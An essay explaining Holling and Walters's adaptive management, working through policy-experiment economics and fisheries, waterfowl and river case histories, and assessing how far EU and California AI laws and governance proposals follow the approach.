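# Holling and Walters's adaptive management as a model for AI regulation

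## What is adaptive management, and when is a policy experiment worth its cost?

Adaptive management is a way of managing under uncertainty so that each decision also produces knowledge that improves later ones. Managers write down rival hypotheses about what a policy will do, act, monitor the result, and revise. C.S. Holling and Carl Walters, ecologists at the University of British Columbia, developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s for fisheries, forests and other living resources. Several writers now recommend it, or ideas descended from it, for regulating artificial intelligence. The method's characteristic tool is the policy experiment, a deliberate change of policy designed to test rival hypotheses against each other. Such experiments can mean spending money or losing fish, and sometimes the knowledge gained isn't worth the loss. Much of Walters's work on the method concerns how to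 tell when an experiment is worthwhile.

### From impact reviews to modelling workshops

Adaptive management grew out of dissatisfaction with environmental impact assessment. Typically, a developer designed a project on economic grounds, and assessors then reviewed its likely effects. Holling (1978), in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, objected to this "fixed review of an independently designed policy". By the time the review began, the designers had settled the fundamentals. The assessors didn't know which effects would matter, so they measured whatever they could and described the system at one moment. Holling's group thought that most effects of a large project were impossible to foresee, and that a single prediction made before construction was therefore unreliable.

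People had long coped with ignorance by trial and error, trying policies without a design and keeping those that seemed to work. Holling thought this had worked well when someone survived the error and learned from it, the damage was reversible, and the experimenter was willing to start again. Large modern projects make all of these conditions harder to meet. Engineers can test the parts of a nuclear plant until they fail, but not the whole plant, and a government that has sunk capital and prestige into a scheme tends to patch it rather than abandon it. Holling wanted policies designed so that people could again recover from their mistakes.

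The 1978 book came out of a 1974 workshop held by the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment, an international scientific body. Holling's group then worked for two years with the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Laxenburg, Austria, and the United Nations Environment Programme sponsored the work.

In place of the one-off review, the group offered a series of workshops in which scientists, managers and policymakers built a computer simulation together. Two or three analysts ran the process, and up to twenty specialists attended each meeting. At the first meeting, the participants listed the possible actions, the outcomes they cared about, and the period and area to consider, then built a rough working model. The scientists supplied the ecology and economics, and the managers kept them from adding too much detail. Between meetings,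 the analysts refined the model and the specialists looked for missing data. IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary for executives, sets out a year's timetable, with workshops in February, April and September, a report at the end of December, and monitoring and further workshops after that.

Holling and Sundstrom (2015) recall in *Adaptive Management, a Personal History* that when nobody knew how one thing affected another, the group put rival hypotheses about the relationship into the model and ran each one. They researched the relationship if the choice of hypothesis changed the behaviour of the whole system, and otherwise forgot about it.

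But research often could not settle the matter. Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, reports that few of the workshop models fed directly into policy, and that they kept exposing gaps in knowledge about processes whose effects appear only over large areas or long periods. His example is the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia. Records from 1939 to 1973 showed the number of harvestable fish rising roughly in line with the number of adults that managers had let through to spawn four years earlier. At some point more spawners must stop producing more fish, but managers had never let enough through to find out where. Walters drew two curves that fitted the records equally well, but only one predicted much larger harvests from a larger spawning run.

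The obvious test was to let more fish spawn. Some biologists opposed it because fishermen would lose catch in the meantime, and perhaps confidence in the managers too. They also argued that more research on the salmon's life cycle might give the answer without disturbing anyone. Walters doubted this, because problems such as disease might appear only when the spawning grounds were actually crowded. His main conclusion was therefore that management itself has to serve as the experiment.

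### Passive and active adaptation

Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, distinguish three ways to manage adaptively. In trial and error, the early choices are more or less haphazard. In passive adaptive management, the manager fits a single best model to the data so far, acts as though it were true, and updates it as new data arrive. In active adaptive management, the manager considers several rival models and chooses a policy partly to learn which of them is right.

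Passive management is what a sensible agency might do without any theory. The first of Walters and Holling's two objections to it is that it tends to produce confounding, where managers cannot tell a policy's effect from that of something else that changed at the same time. Even after more than fifty years of monitoring some fisheries, scientists still argued bitterly over whether fishing or the environment had caused their declines. In Walters's account, a run of bad years shrinks the stock, and the manager prudently cuts the harvest. The stock then recovers, either because of the cut or because the weather improved. Since the manager always cuts in bad years, further cycles of decline and recovery do not reveal the cause.

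The other objection is that a passive manager may never discover a better policy. If the right and wrong models predict the same results while the manager follows the wrong one, the data will keep fitting the wrong model. The Fraser managers were in roughly this position.

Walters and Holling add a case from the Florida Everglades, where wading birds had declined drastically. In 1985 the authorities began releasing water in a more natural seasonal pattern, on the hypothesis that the birds needed it. The new policy might have worked. But some of the birds, especially white ibis, may have moved their nesting to the Carolinas, or the decline may have come from the loss of marshes at the edge of the system, mostly outside the area the plan affected. If either was true, the birds would not return, and monitoring inside the area would not show why. An active design would have started from all three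 hypotheses and probably monitored a different area.

There are still good arguments for the passive approach, and Walters makes many of them himself. Estimates based on little data change a lot from year to year, so a manager who follows them will vary the policy enough to learn something without planning an experiment. A manager who is already close to the best policy can also gain little by finding it exactly. In typical models of Pacific salmon, the average yield stays within 10% of its maximum as long as the spawning stock is within about 30% of the best level.

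Whether the passive approach works depends largely on the condition of the stock when the data begin. Walters cites simulations by his colleague Ray Hilborn in which passive policies performed very well on stocks that nobody had yet fished but often failed badly on stocks that were already overfished. In the overfished stocks, the estimates often never revealed the overfishing, so the policy kept the stock depleted. Starting with an overfished stock is the usual situation, since agencies rarely collect good data before a fishery is in trouble. Walters had also watched managers respond to a startling new estimate by rechecking the sums, finding no error, and carrying on with the old one. In theory, passive adaptation works partly because the policy changes abruptly, but real managers prevent those changes.

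The case for active experiments is strongest when long, steady management has left managers with a narrow range of experience and at least one plausible model predicts a better result outside that range.

### What an answer is worth

Engineers had met the same problem in control theory. The Soviet mathematician Fel'dbaum pointed out in 1960 that an action can both steer a system and reveal how it works. These two aims often conflict, because the action that steers best according to present beliefs may reveal very little. A dual control policy is designed to strike the best balance between them over time.

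Walters counts knowledge as a benefit only so far as it improves later results. Suppose two models agree on the best size for a fish stock, but one also predicts an irreversible collapse if the stock falls very low. A biologist might want to know which model is right, but the manager should not try to find out, because the answer would not change how the stock should be managed.

The value of information is how much better decisions are expected to turn out if someone removes an uncertainty first. It equals the average of the best results available under each hypothesis, weighted by the probability of each, minus the expected result of the single policy that looks best without knowing which hypothesis is true. If one policy is best under every hypothesis, the value is zero. A large value does not show that any particular experiment would provide the information, so Walters lists further conditions.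 The choice of policy must make a real difference to results, some policies must be more informative than others, and no single model can already be very probable.

Walters and Holling recommend laying out the problem in a decision table, with policies as rows and hypotheses as columns. For a single stock like the Fraser sockeye, they give the present policy a long-term value of 1.0 whichever hypothesis is true. Experimentally increasing the stock is worth 0.5 if the present level was already best and 2.0 if a larger stock is more productive. The experiment therefore has the higher expected value unless the probability that the present level is best exceeds two-thirds. An official who looks mainly at the worst outcome will refuse the experiment even when its expected value is higher. Walters and Holling find that attitude understandable but hard to justify in someone who acts for the public.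 They also note that a high enough discount rate on future harvests would shrink the 2.0 and remove the case for experimenting.

### Ten units instead of one

The calculation changes when a manager can try different policies on several similar units, such as lakes or fish stocks, and compare the results. Walters and Holling work through an example with ten units. The baseline policy yields 1.0 per unit per year. The experimental policy yields 0.5 under a conservative hypothesis, which holds that the baseline is already best, and 1.2 under an optimistic one. The experimental policy's effects do not last beyond the year.

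If p is the probability that the conservative hypothesis is true, the experimental policy has an expected yield of 0.5p + 1.2(1 − p), or 1.2 − 0.7p. This exceeds 1.0 only when p is below 2/7, about 0.29. If every unit must have the same treatment and nobody will learn anything from the result, the manager should switch when p is below 2/7 and otherwise keep the current policy. The same rule applies to a manager who has only one unit and ignores learning.

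Suppose the manager can treat some units and not others, and thinks the two hypotheses equally likely (p = 0.5). The following hand calculation uses the 1990 paper's figures but is not in the paper. The experimental policy yields 0.85 on average, so treating one unit for one year loses an average of 0.15. If the optimistic hypothesis is true, switching all ten units would gain 2.0 a year. Since there is an even chance of that, knowing which hypothesis is true is worth up to 1.0 a year.

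One unit observed for one year does not reveal the truth, because yields vary for other reasons. Walters and Holling assume that each unit's result follows a normal distribution around its true average, with a variance of 0.25. The manager revises p by Bayes's rule:

new p = Lp / [Lp + L′(1 − p)]

Here L is the likelihood of the observed result if the conservative hypothesis is true, and L′ is its likelihood if the optimistic one is true. Suppose the treated unit yields 1.2. That result is about 0.38 times as likely under the conservative hypothesis as under the optimistic one, so p falls from 0.50 to about 0.27. This is just under 2/7, so the manager should switch all ten units after that single observation.

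If the conservative hypothesis is true, noise alone will push one unit's result high enough to trigger the switch about 9% of the time. If the optimistic hypothesis is true, the result will be too low to trigger it nearly half the time. The table below accounts for both errors and assumes that the manager experiments for one year at p = 0.5, then chooses one policy for all ten units and keeps to it.

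| Units treated in the trial year | Expected cost of the trial | Expected gain in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.96 |

Even the one-unit trial recovers its cost within a year. For a manager who had only that one unit, the trial would have the same cost of 0.15 but a tenth of the gain, 0.03 a year, so it would take about five years to recover its cost. Much of the appeal of replicated units is that one can bear the cost of a trial and all of them can use the result. Of the four options in the table, treating two units is best if the result will guide policy for only one year, and treating all ten is best if it will guide policy for five years or more.

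In Walters and Holling's full solution, the manager keeps learning for more than one year, and finding the best policy takes a computer. The method, stochastic dynamic programming, works backwards from the final year. In that year knowledge has no further use, so the manager takes the policy with the higher expected yield. For the year before, the computer tries every number of treated units at each possible value of p. It adds the immediate yield to the average future value of the beliefs the manager might then hold, and keeps the number with the highest total. It then repeats the calculation for each earlier year.

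The optimum is to treat all ten units when p is below about 0.45, and progressively fewer as p rises above that. When p is between 2/7 and 0.45, the manager should apply the experimental policy everywhere despite expecting it to lose yield this year, only because the results will be useful later. A scientist who wanted the most precise comparison would treat five units and leave five alone every year, whatever p is. The manager's optimum differs because the manager benefits from precision only while it might change a decision.

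This analysis assumes that outcomes in the units are independent. If a warm year raises or lowers yields in all ten lakes together, ten results provide little more information than one. Walters and Holling find that the manager should then treat fewer units, and should stop experimenting at a lower value of p. A treatment may also work differently in warm and cold years. When survival collapsed at several Canadian salmon hatcheries, the hatcheries' defenders blamed warm seas. Critics pointed out that wild salmon in the same seas had not declined consistently, and the defenders answered that hatchery fish might be more sensitive to warmth. Only starting hatcheries in different years could settle the dispute. Walters and Holling call this approach a staircase design, and it needs far more units than most field studies can obtain.

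### Why timid experiments do badly

An experiment can be small because it treats only a few systems, such as one lake in ten, or because it changes a single system only slightly. Walters and Holling advise against the second kind. In the computations available to them, the best choice for a single harvested stock in any year was either to ignore the uncertainty or to make a fairly dramatic change. Minor changes lowered the average yield and provided little information.

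The ten-unit example illustrates why, although again the calculation is not the paper's. Suppose the change is one-fifth as large and its effects shrink in proportion, so that a unit yields 0.9 or 1.04 instead of 0.5 or 1.2. At even odds, the expected loss falls from 0.15 to 0.03 a year. But the natural variation stays the same, so a result of 1.04 moves p only from 0.50 to 0.49. The evidence falls twenty-five-fold, while the loss falls only five-fold. A manager would need twenty-five years of the smaller change to learn as much as from one year of the larger one, and would lose 0.75 in total instead of 0.15.

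Gradual adjustment, which cautious agencies tend to prefer, performs poorly for the same reason. But the example assumes that a failed treatment does no harm beyond the year, so it leaves out one danger of bold changes. Walters acknowledges that where a stock might collapse below some unknown threshold, the most informative policy would be to push it back and forth across the suspected threshold, which he calls a very dangerous prescription for a manager.

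## What happened when agencies tried it?

Few of the agencies that planned policy experiments went on to run them. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, counted 25 planning exercises he had joined over twenty years. Seven led to large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two others, the planners could not find a practical experiment to try. In the remaining sixteen, the planners either had stopped without a visible product or were still refining their computer models.

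Ten years later the record looked much the same. By then people had made more than 100 attempts, on problems ranging from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters (2007) judged most of them failures because no experimental programme ever began, and found serious monitoring problems in the handful that did. He traced most of the failures to three causes: agencies lacked the money for extra monitoring, decision makers would not admit uncertainty, and nobody was willing to do the hard work of leading a new and complicated programme.

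By this demanding standard, an agency that monitored carefully and revised its rules every year would count as a failure if it never ran a deliberate experiment, even though the method's best-known success worked in much the same way.

### Thirty years of duck seasons

The US Fish and Wildlife Service sets the limits within which states may allow duck hunting, including the length of the season and the number of birds a hunter may take in a day. Biologists have long disagreed about whether hunting deaths add to the year's other deaths (additive mortality) or are partly or fully offset because fewer birds later die of other causes (compensatory mortality). They also disagreed about how sharply mallards' breeding success falls as their numbers rise, an effect called density dependence.

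In 1992 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and its state and Canadian partners set up a working group to review the science behind the harvest rules, and in 1995 the Service adopted the group's proposal for adaptive management. The Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), which covers the 2025 season, describes the original design. It required a short list of possible rules, a set of rival population models, a weight for each model's probability, and an objective. For mallards in the middle of the continent, the objective is to maximize the total harvest over the long run, which requires keeping the population healthy. There were four models, one for each combination of answers to the two disputes.

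Each model predicted the next year's breeding population. Crews then surveyed the ducks and their ponds from the air, and analysts used Bayes's rule to give more weight to the models that had predicted well and less to the others. A computer worked out the best hunting rule for every combination of mallards, ponds and weights, using the same backward calculation that Walters and Holling used for their ten units. The Service looked up the current combination to set the season, then repeated the process the next year.

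The table lists the options for the Mississippi Flyway, one of the four migration routes the United States uses to manage waterfowl. The last column gives the mallard counts that lead to each option when there are about 5.25 million ponds and the previous season was liberal.

| Option | Season length | Ducks per day | Expected share of adult male mallards taken | Mallards counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
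| Closed | none | none | 0.9% | 3.75 million or fewer |
| Restrictive | 30 days | 3 | 5.5% | 4 to 4.75 million |
| Moderate | 45 days | 6 | 9.4% | 5 million |
| Liberal | 60 days | 6 | 11.1% | 5.25 million or more |

In 2024 the surveys found 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds, so the strategy prescribed a liberal season for 2025.

The programme learned more about breeding than about hunting. In 2006, after about a decade of updating, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service put 91% of the weight on models in which breeding depended only weakly on population density, which went a long way towards settling that question. It put only 58%, little better than even odds, on models in which hunting deaths added to natural deaths rather than replacing them.

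In 2022 the Service replaced the weighted mallard models with a single model that estimates how strongly hunting reduces survival. The estimate is updated each year, so the report for the 2025 season contains no weights for these mallards. The new estimates fall between the old hypotheses. A hand calculation from them, which is not in the report, suggests that about 76% of adult males would survive a year without hunting and about 69% survive a year under liberal rules. If every bird killed by hunters were an extra death, about 66% would survive under liberal rules.

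Progress was probably slow partly because the rules hardly changed. The seasons from 1998 to 2023 were all liberal, so the Service has never observed how many mallards hunters take under the present restrictive and moderate options. It estimates their effects by scaling from the liberal seasons. The strategy also gave the Service no reason to choose another option. The mallard count has not fallen below 6.2 million since 1992, and the 2025 strategy prescribes a liberal season at 6 million or more, regardless of the number of ponds.

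The Service did learn something from one change. In 2002 it allowed seasons to open about a week earlier and close about a week later, and expected this to raise the mallard harvest rate by about 15%. Later data lowered the estimate to about 4%. But the Service warns that a reliable estimate would need controls and randomly assigned treatments, and it had neither. By the definitions used here, the programme kept rival models, as an active manager does, but mostly learned passively, from the results of the policy it preferred.

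Johnson and Pine (2026) report in *Governing for Learning* that the managers also found the largest possible harvest to be a poor proxy for what hunters valued, which was taking part and enjoying the hunt. That led to a wider review of the objectives, rules and models. A 2012 revision of the North American Waterfowl Management Plan called for joining the harvest programme to the programmes that protect habitat, but different authorities run them and no fundamental reorganisation has followed.

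Even this programme has had trouble paying for its data. In the Harvest Management Working Group's *2023 Annual Meeting Report* (2024), members from the Atlantic states complained that the Service was changing its surveys out of "financial necessity", and members from the Central Flyway pointed to budgets that had been flat for more than ten years. The meeting included a session called "An emerging crisis for AHM" (adaptive harvest management).

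Under a procedure adopted in 2013, the Service chooses each season's rules the previous autumn, before it has counted the next spring's ducks. Its simulations suggested that the delay would make little difference. But after a drought in 2021, biologists in the Mississippi Flyway doubted that a liberal season was right for 2022–23, and found that nobody had defined which conditions would justify reopening the decision. The 2013 procedure had called for federal and state officials to write those criteria together, but by the end of 2023 they had not started.

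The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service changed the procedure again in June 2026. Its *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) replaces annual federal rulemaking with a memorandum issued every three years, and updated sooner if the decision frameworks prescribe a change. Officials will still review the biological data and decide harvest levels every year, according to the Service's *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026). In its *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, the American conservation group Ducks Unlimited expects liberal seasons again in 2027–28, although mallard numbers are down.

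### Salmon and the problem of several causes at once

Canada's $300 million salmon hatchery programme had no comparable design. Survival of its coho and chinook salmon at sea had been falling since the mid-1970s. Walters explains that the hatcheries had increased their releases of young fish over the same period that ocean temperatures and currents shifted. The programme's defenders blamed warm seas for the losses. Critics suspected that the sea could support only so many salmon, in which case the extra releases were wasted and might also be harming wild fish.

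If the hatcheries had opened in different years, managers could have checked whether survival fell a certain number of years after each opening or in the same warm years at all of them. Without that comparison, they were left with cutting releases on purpose and watching what happened. Walters estimates that such an experiment would cost $10 million to $100 million a year in lost commercial and recreational catches. Staggering the openings might have provided some of the same information for much less money.

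On the Columbia River, dam operators released more water in spring to carry young salmon past predators and out to sea faster. This "water budget" cost more than $40 million a year in lost electricity. Kai Lee's *Compass and Gyroscope* (1993) had made the Columbia a prominent example of adaptive management, but Walters found it hard to imagine a worse-planned experiment, because hatchery practices, habitat, other uses of the water and survival at sea were all changing during the same years. He would have alternated high and ordinary flows in two-year blocks, which would have reduced both the confounding and the loss of power.

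The Everglades Rainfall Plan changed water releases in 1985, and more modelling followed. Walters expected the new, very detailed models to show that water management could explain the loss of wading birds, but not to rule out the other explanations.

### A flood in the Grand Canyon

Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River, holds back the spring floods that used to run through the Grand Canyon. In 1996 its operators released an experimental flood. Scientists could see sediment moving and beaches forming within days or weeks, and Walters hoped the publicity would show other officials that they could gain from being open about uncertainty.

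Populations of fish and other vertebrates take longer to respond, and seldom show the full effect of a change in less than a decade or two. The people who pay for a flood are therefore often not the people who use the results. Walters estimated that restoring seasonal peak flows on rivers like the Colorado would cost several million dollars a year in lost power at each dam.

Walters thought money was a smaller obstacle than disagreement among people who all wanted to protect the canyon. Under steady flows, foreign plants had spread along the banks, insects had multiplied in them, songbirds and peregrine falcons had done well, and anglers had a trout fishery. Floods large enough to help endangered native fish might damage all of this. Walters feared that officials would compromise on small floods, which might rebuild beaches for boaters but do nothing for the native fish. Such a compromise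 would have the same weakness as other timid experiments, and officials would have a political reason to choose it.

By 2026 the managers' more urgent problem was that smallmouth bass might establish themselves below the dam. Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam, had fallen and the water had warmed, making it easier for non-native fish to pass through. Johnson and Pine observe that institutions in this position tend to ask scientists for a single forecast of how bad the invasion will be and which measure will stop it. They would prefer managers to write down competing hypotheses, choose monitoring that can distinguish among them, and state in advance how their actions will change as evidence comes in.

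### Bad models or bad incentives?

The usual explanation for this record, according to Johnson and Pine, is technical: poor models, inadequate monitoring, or too little involvement of the people affected. Evidence supports the first two. A river model has to follow water over minutes and tens of metres, then predict animal populations over decades. It typically multiplies several survival rates together, so if one is twice its true value, the predicted number of young fish doubles too. Adding detail can make the predictions worse because each new rate is usually estimated from less data.

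Better modelling would have helped less than many agencies assumed. Past data were often not enough to choose between rival models, as with the two Fraser River curves. Yet in seven of Walters's exercises, the agencies spent their money on more data and larger models instead of an experiment. At one workshop, an official called the simple models "toy models" that "real models" would eventually replace.

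Models did help when planners used them to rule out bad ideas. On the Kootenai River, in the upper Columbia basin, white sturgeon had stopped breeding successfully after Libby Dam was built. Walters and a colleague found that the timing fitted a loss of summer flow. If the cause had been the loss of backwater habitat, the failure should have come many years earlier, and if it had been a loss of nutrients, several years later. That result alone could save the managers from paying to fertilise the river to help the sturgeon.

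Cost is a better reason for refusing an experiment, though Walters thought agencies often miscalculated it by treating the present policy as free. Nuclear power stations on the Hudson River were drawing in and killing fish larvae. Coordinating their refuelling shutdowns to give the larvae a break every second year would have cost several million dollars a year and shown how much the stations affected the fish population. Environmental groups were demanding cooling towers instead, which would cost up to $1 billion. At that price, even a 10% chance of having to build them is an expected cost of $100 million. Walters admits that a power company has no objective way to decide whether the chance is 10%. He also accepts that some experiments are not worth doing. To find out whether fishing or the environment drives Pacific halibut numbers, managers would have to allow heavy fishing to continue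 while the stock declined.

An official who starts an experiment faces immediate protest and may be embarrassed by the result. The harm from delay comes later, perhaps after someone else has taken over the job, and sometimes the problem goes away by itself. Walters therefore calls inaction a rational choice for many officials. Scientists also had a reason to support inaction, since delay meant more research funding. Fisheries scientists also overstated their confidence, because they expected the industry to seize on the most optimistic figure in any honest range.

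Johnson and Pine build on this and treat the failures as predictable results of how agencies work. Agencies reward stability, consistency and following procedure. Someone who changes course on good evidence appears to admit that the earlier decision was wrong, and over time agencies tend to promote people who avoid that situation. Johnson and Pine therefore want agencies to reward managers for revising their decisions, and to employ a trained decision analyst with no policy agenda to carry each programme from planning into practice.

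They also warn against expecting consultation to solve the problem. On the Missouri River, after decades of lawsuits, Congress authorised a committee of federal, state, tribal and private representatives to advise on the recovery of endangered species. The committee raised economic concerns that planners had neglected, and independent scientific review built some trust. But some members worked outside the committee to restrict the recovery programme.

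The institutional explanation is more convincing than the technical one for cases like the Columbia, where a better design was available and would have cost less, but it is harder to establish as a general rule. Johnson and Pine draw on long experience, including Johnson's own work on the duck programme, but they do not compare agencies systematically. Agencies with good incentives may also have good monitoring, and a handful of case histories cannot separate their effects. The duck programme also counts against a simple version of their argument, since it has lasted three decades inside an ordinary federal bureaucracy.

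Several features of that programme help explain why it lasted. The Service had to set hunting rules every year, whether or not it wanted to learn anything. Much of the monitoring already existed, with surveys of breeding mallards in Alaska going back to 1955. One agency made the final decision. It chose from a short list of rules, could reverse its choice the following year, and could express its objective as a number. Walters found that most of the experiments under way elsewhere in 1997 had a similar setting, with a single lead agency and a few dedicated people. The Everglades, the Columbia and the upper Mississippi, by contrast, each had several agencies with overlapping powers.

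The Service also kept the rules tolerable to hunters. In 2003, at the state councils' request, it agreed not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. When it stopped counting Alaskan birds in 2008, it first converted that threshold to 5.25 million, which made closed seasons 70% more frequent in simulations. It then settled on 4.75 million, which kept the expected results about the same as before. Because the liberal option kept coming out best, the Service never had to ask hunters to give up part of a season to gain information, whereas the Fraser River experiment would have asked fishermen for that kind of sacrifice.

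## How far do AI laws and proposals follow the model?

Most writers who want AI rules to adapt ask for monitoring and regular review. Few ask regulators to write down rival hypotheses, or to apply different rules to similar cases and compare the results. The laws likewise require companies to report incidents and officials to reconsider the rules from time to time, but they contain no predictions that could be tested against the reports.

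### From fisheries to AI policy

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) cite Holling's 1978 book. They compare AI to other complex systems, such as financial markets, in which small changes can have large effects and a failure in one network can spread to others. Because nobody can reliably forecast how such systems will behave, they want AI rules to be "feedback-driven processes" that respond to new information while keeping society's larger goals fixed. They also want policymakers to seek out evidence and act before it is complete, for example by changing a safety standard based on interim test results. They do not ask for rival hypotheses or designed comparisons.

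Kolt and colleagues looked at four frameworks: a voluntary American risk framework, China's interim measures on generative AI, President Biden's 2023 executive order and the European Union's AI Act. All four can change, but none specifies what information would prompt a change. Kolt and colleagues think this may be an advantage, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency. But an official who never said what would count as failure can interpret almost any result as success. A rule that is easy to change also does not necessarily produce learning. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025 without having to show that it had failed.

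Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, drew instead on adaptive governance, a broader successor to adaptive management in which institutions and stakeholders learn together, with or without designed experiments. They objected to writing a law and leaving it alone for five or ten years. They proposed standing committees inside government that would consult outside experts, fixed rounds of revision, and a shorter procedure for adopting the committees' recommendations. Governments could start with pilot programmes for a few measures. But Reuel and Undheim did not ask for comparison groups or predictions. Under high uncertainty they recommended "testing things out and revising quickly if measures prove counterproductive", which is close to trial and error.

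Reuel and Undheim's main example was the AI Act. The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by purpose, and general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT fitted none of its categories. Legislators could add rules for these models only because they were still negotiating the law. The final text presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Reuel and Undheim also complained that the law had no provision for updating this threshold. They were wrong, since Article 51(3) lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change it.

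### Eight laws and fourteen criteria

Like Kolt and colleagues, the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel starts from complexity science, but he tests actual laws. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), he checked eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 against 14 criteria in four groups.

| Group | What Schrepel looked for | The eight laws | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A duty to collect data, real-time monitoring, machine-readable reports | About 75% require some data collection, but only one requires real-time monitoring | Yearly reports on a few subjects, no real-time monitoring |
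| Triggers | Defined indicators, a review timetable, a duty to review | Reviews typically every three to five years; two laws define indicators | Yearly review of prohibited and high-risk uses, four-yearly review of other parts |
| Powers to amend | The procedure, which parts can change, and whether rules can become both stricter and looser | Officials can change technical details, but deeper changes need new legislation | The Commission can change some lists and thresholds, but not the definition of an AI system |
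| Institutions that learn | A body that proposes changes, who can start a revision, consultation, impact assessment | Only the Commission can start a revision | A board of member states can recommend changes, but only the Commission can start a revision |

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that obliges the regulator to review or change a rule. The AI Act's triggers are nearly all dates. The Act lists developments that might justify an amendment, such as new technology or new risks to health, but the Commission decides whether they make one necessary. Schrepel calls this "an option left to political convenience". Schrepel is wrong to say that the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list but not remove them, because Article 7(3) lets it remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk.

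Schrepel proposes separating stable principles from technical rules that officials can change quickly, sending regulators data continuously, and keeping a shared record of what each change achieved. National authorities could start reviews; under one suggested rule, member states with at least 35% of the EU's population could petition for one. Other reviews would start automatically, for instance when harmful incidents became frequent enough. At each scheduled review the regulator would have to propose a change or justify keeping the rule.

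These changes would probably make the laws respond faster. But none of the 14 criteria concerns whether a law includes a prediction of its effects, or whether anyone could distinguish those effects from the effects of other causes. Salmon managers could not make that distinction even with decades of records.

Schrepel comes closest to a designed comparison when discussing products that companies never build because of a rule. Monitoring cannot detect these products, so Schrepel suggests comparing countries with stricter and looser rules, surveying entrepreneurs about abandoned projects, and temporarily exempting some firms from a requirement.

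### How the EU revised the AI Act

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes heavy duties on others it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. Its first major revision began before the high-risk duties applied to anyone. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), or Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that members amended the proposal in March 2026 and on 16 June approved a text agreed with national governments.

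The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July. It delayed the high-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. Legislators did not change the review clause, Article 112.

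The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards, which set out how companies can comply, and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The European standards bodies did miss deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

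There was also political pressure for the reform. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, points to the talk of "burden reduction" and European competitiveness that surrounded it. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates, but calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels mainly gained time. Other critics thought the reform went too far. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch called it a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy and warned that biased models could deny people loans without their knowledge (Euronews, 2025).

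The high-risk duties had no effects to monitor yet, so monitoring data on their effects cannot have driven the delay. Legislators had learned that the system for complying was not ready, which is useful but does not show whether the duties protect people.

One rule that the European Parliament and Council changed had required companies, since February 2025, to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They softened it into a duty to support staff training, without guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge. They cited companies' experience and data on the cost of compliance, especially for small firms, but no evidence on whether the training had prevented any harm. At most, they had measured the rule's costs but not its benefits.

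The review clause had a clearer role in two new bans, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material. For these bans, the European Parliament and Council referred to the yearly review of prohibited uses and to the spread of "nudification" apps. Legislators observed a harm and changed the rule, though one this visible might well have led to a ban without the review clause. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

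The revision may also make later learning harder. The Commission can no longer impose a common template for companies' plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and must instead publish a voluntary one by September 2027. This gives companies more flexibility, but regulators will find it harder to compare their monitoring results.

The two start dates for high-risk systems resemble the staircase design that Walters and Holling recommended for hatcheries only slightly, because hiring software and medical devices are not similar units and legislators staggered the dates to give companies time. Systems already on the market will also stay exempt until their design changes significantly, so older and newer versions of similar products will operate under different rules. This could allow a comparison, but companies choose when to launch and redesign their products, so the two groups may differ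 for other reasons.

### What regulators now hear about

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act. Providers of high-risk systems must normally report such incidents to national authorities within 15 days, and sooner for deaths and the worst disruptions. Few of these reports are likely before December 2027, because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until then.

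Reports about general-purpose models should come sooner. Since August 2025, companies whose models pose systemic risk have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The office gained enforcement powers a year later. Providers of general-purpose models must also document their models and publish a summary of the training data.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models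 they use internally.

SB 53 also provides for review. Starting by 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year, and California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The department therefore reviews which companies the law covers, and only the legislature can adopt its recommendations.

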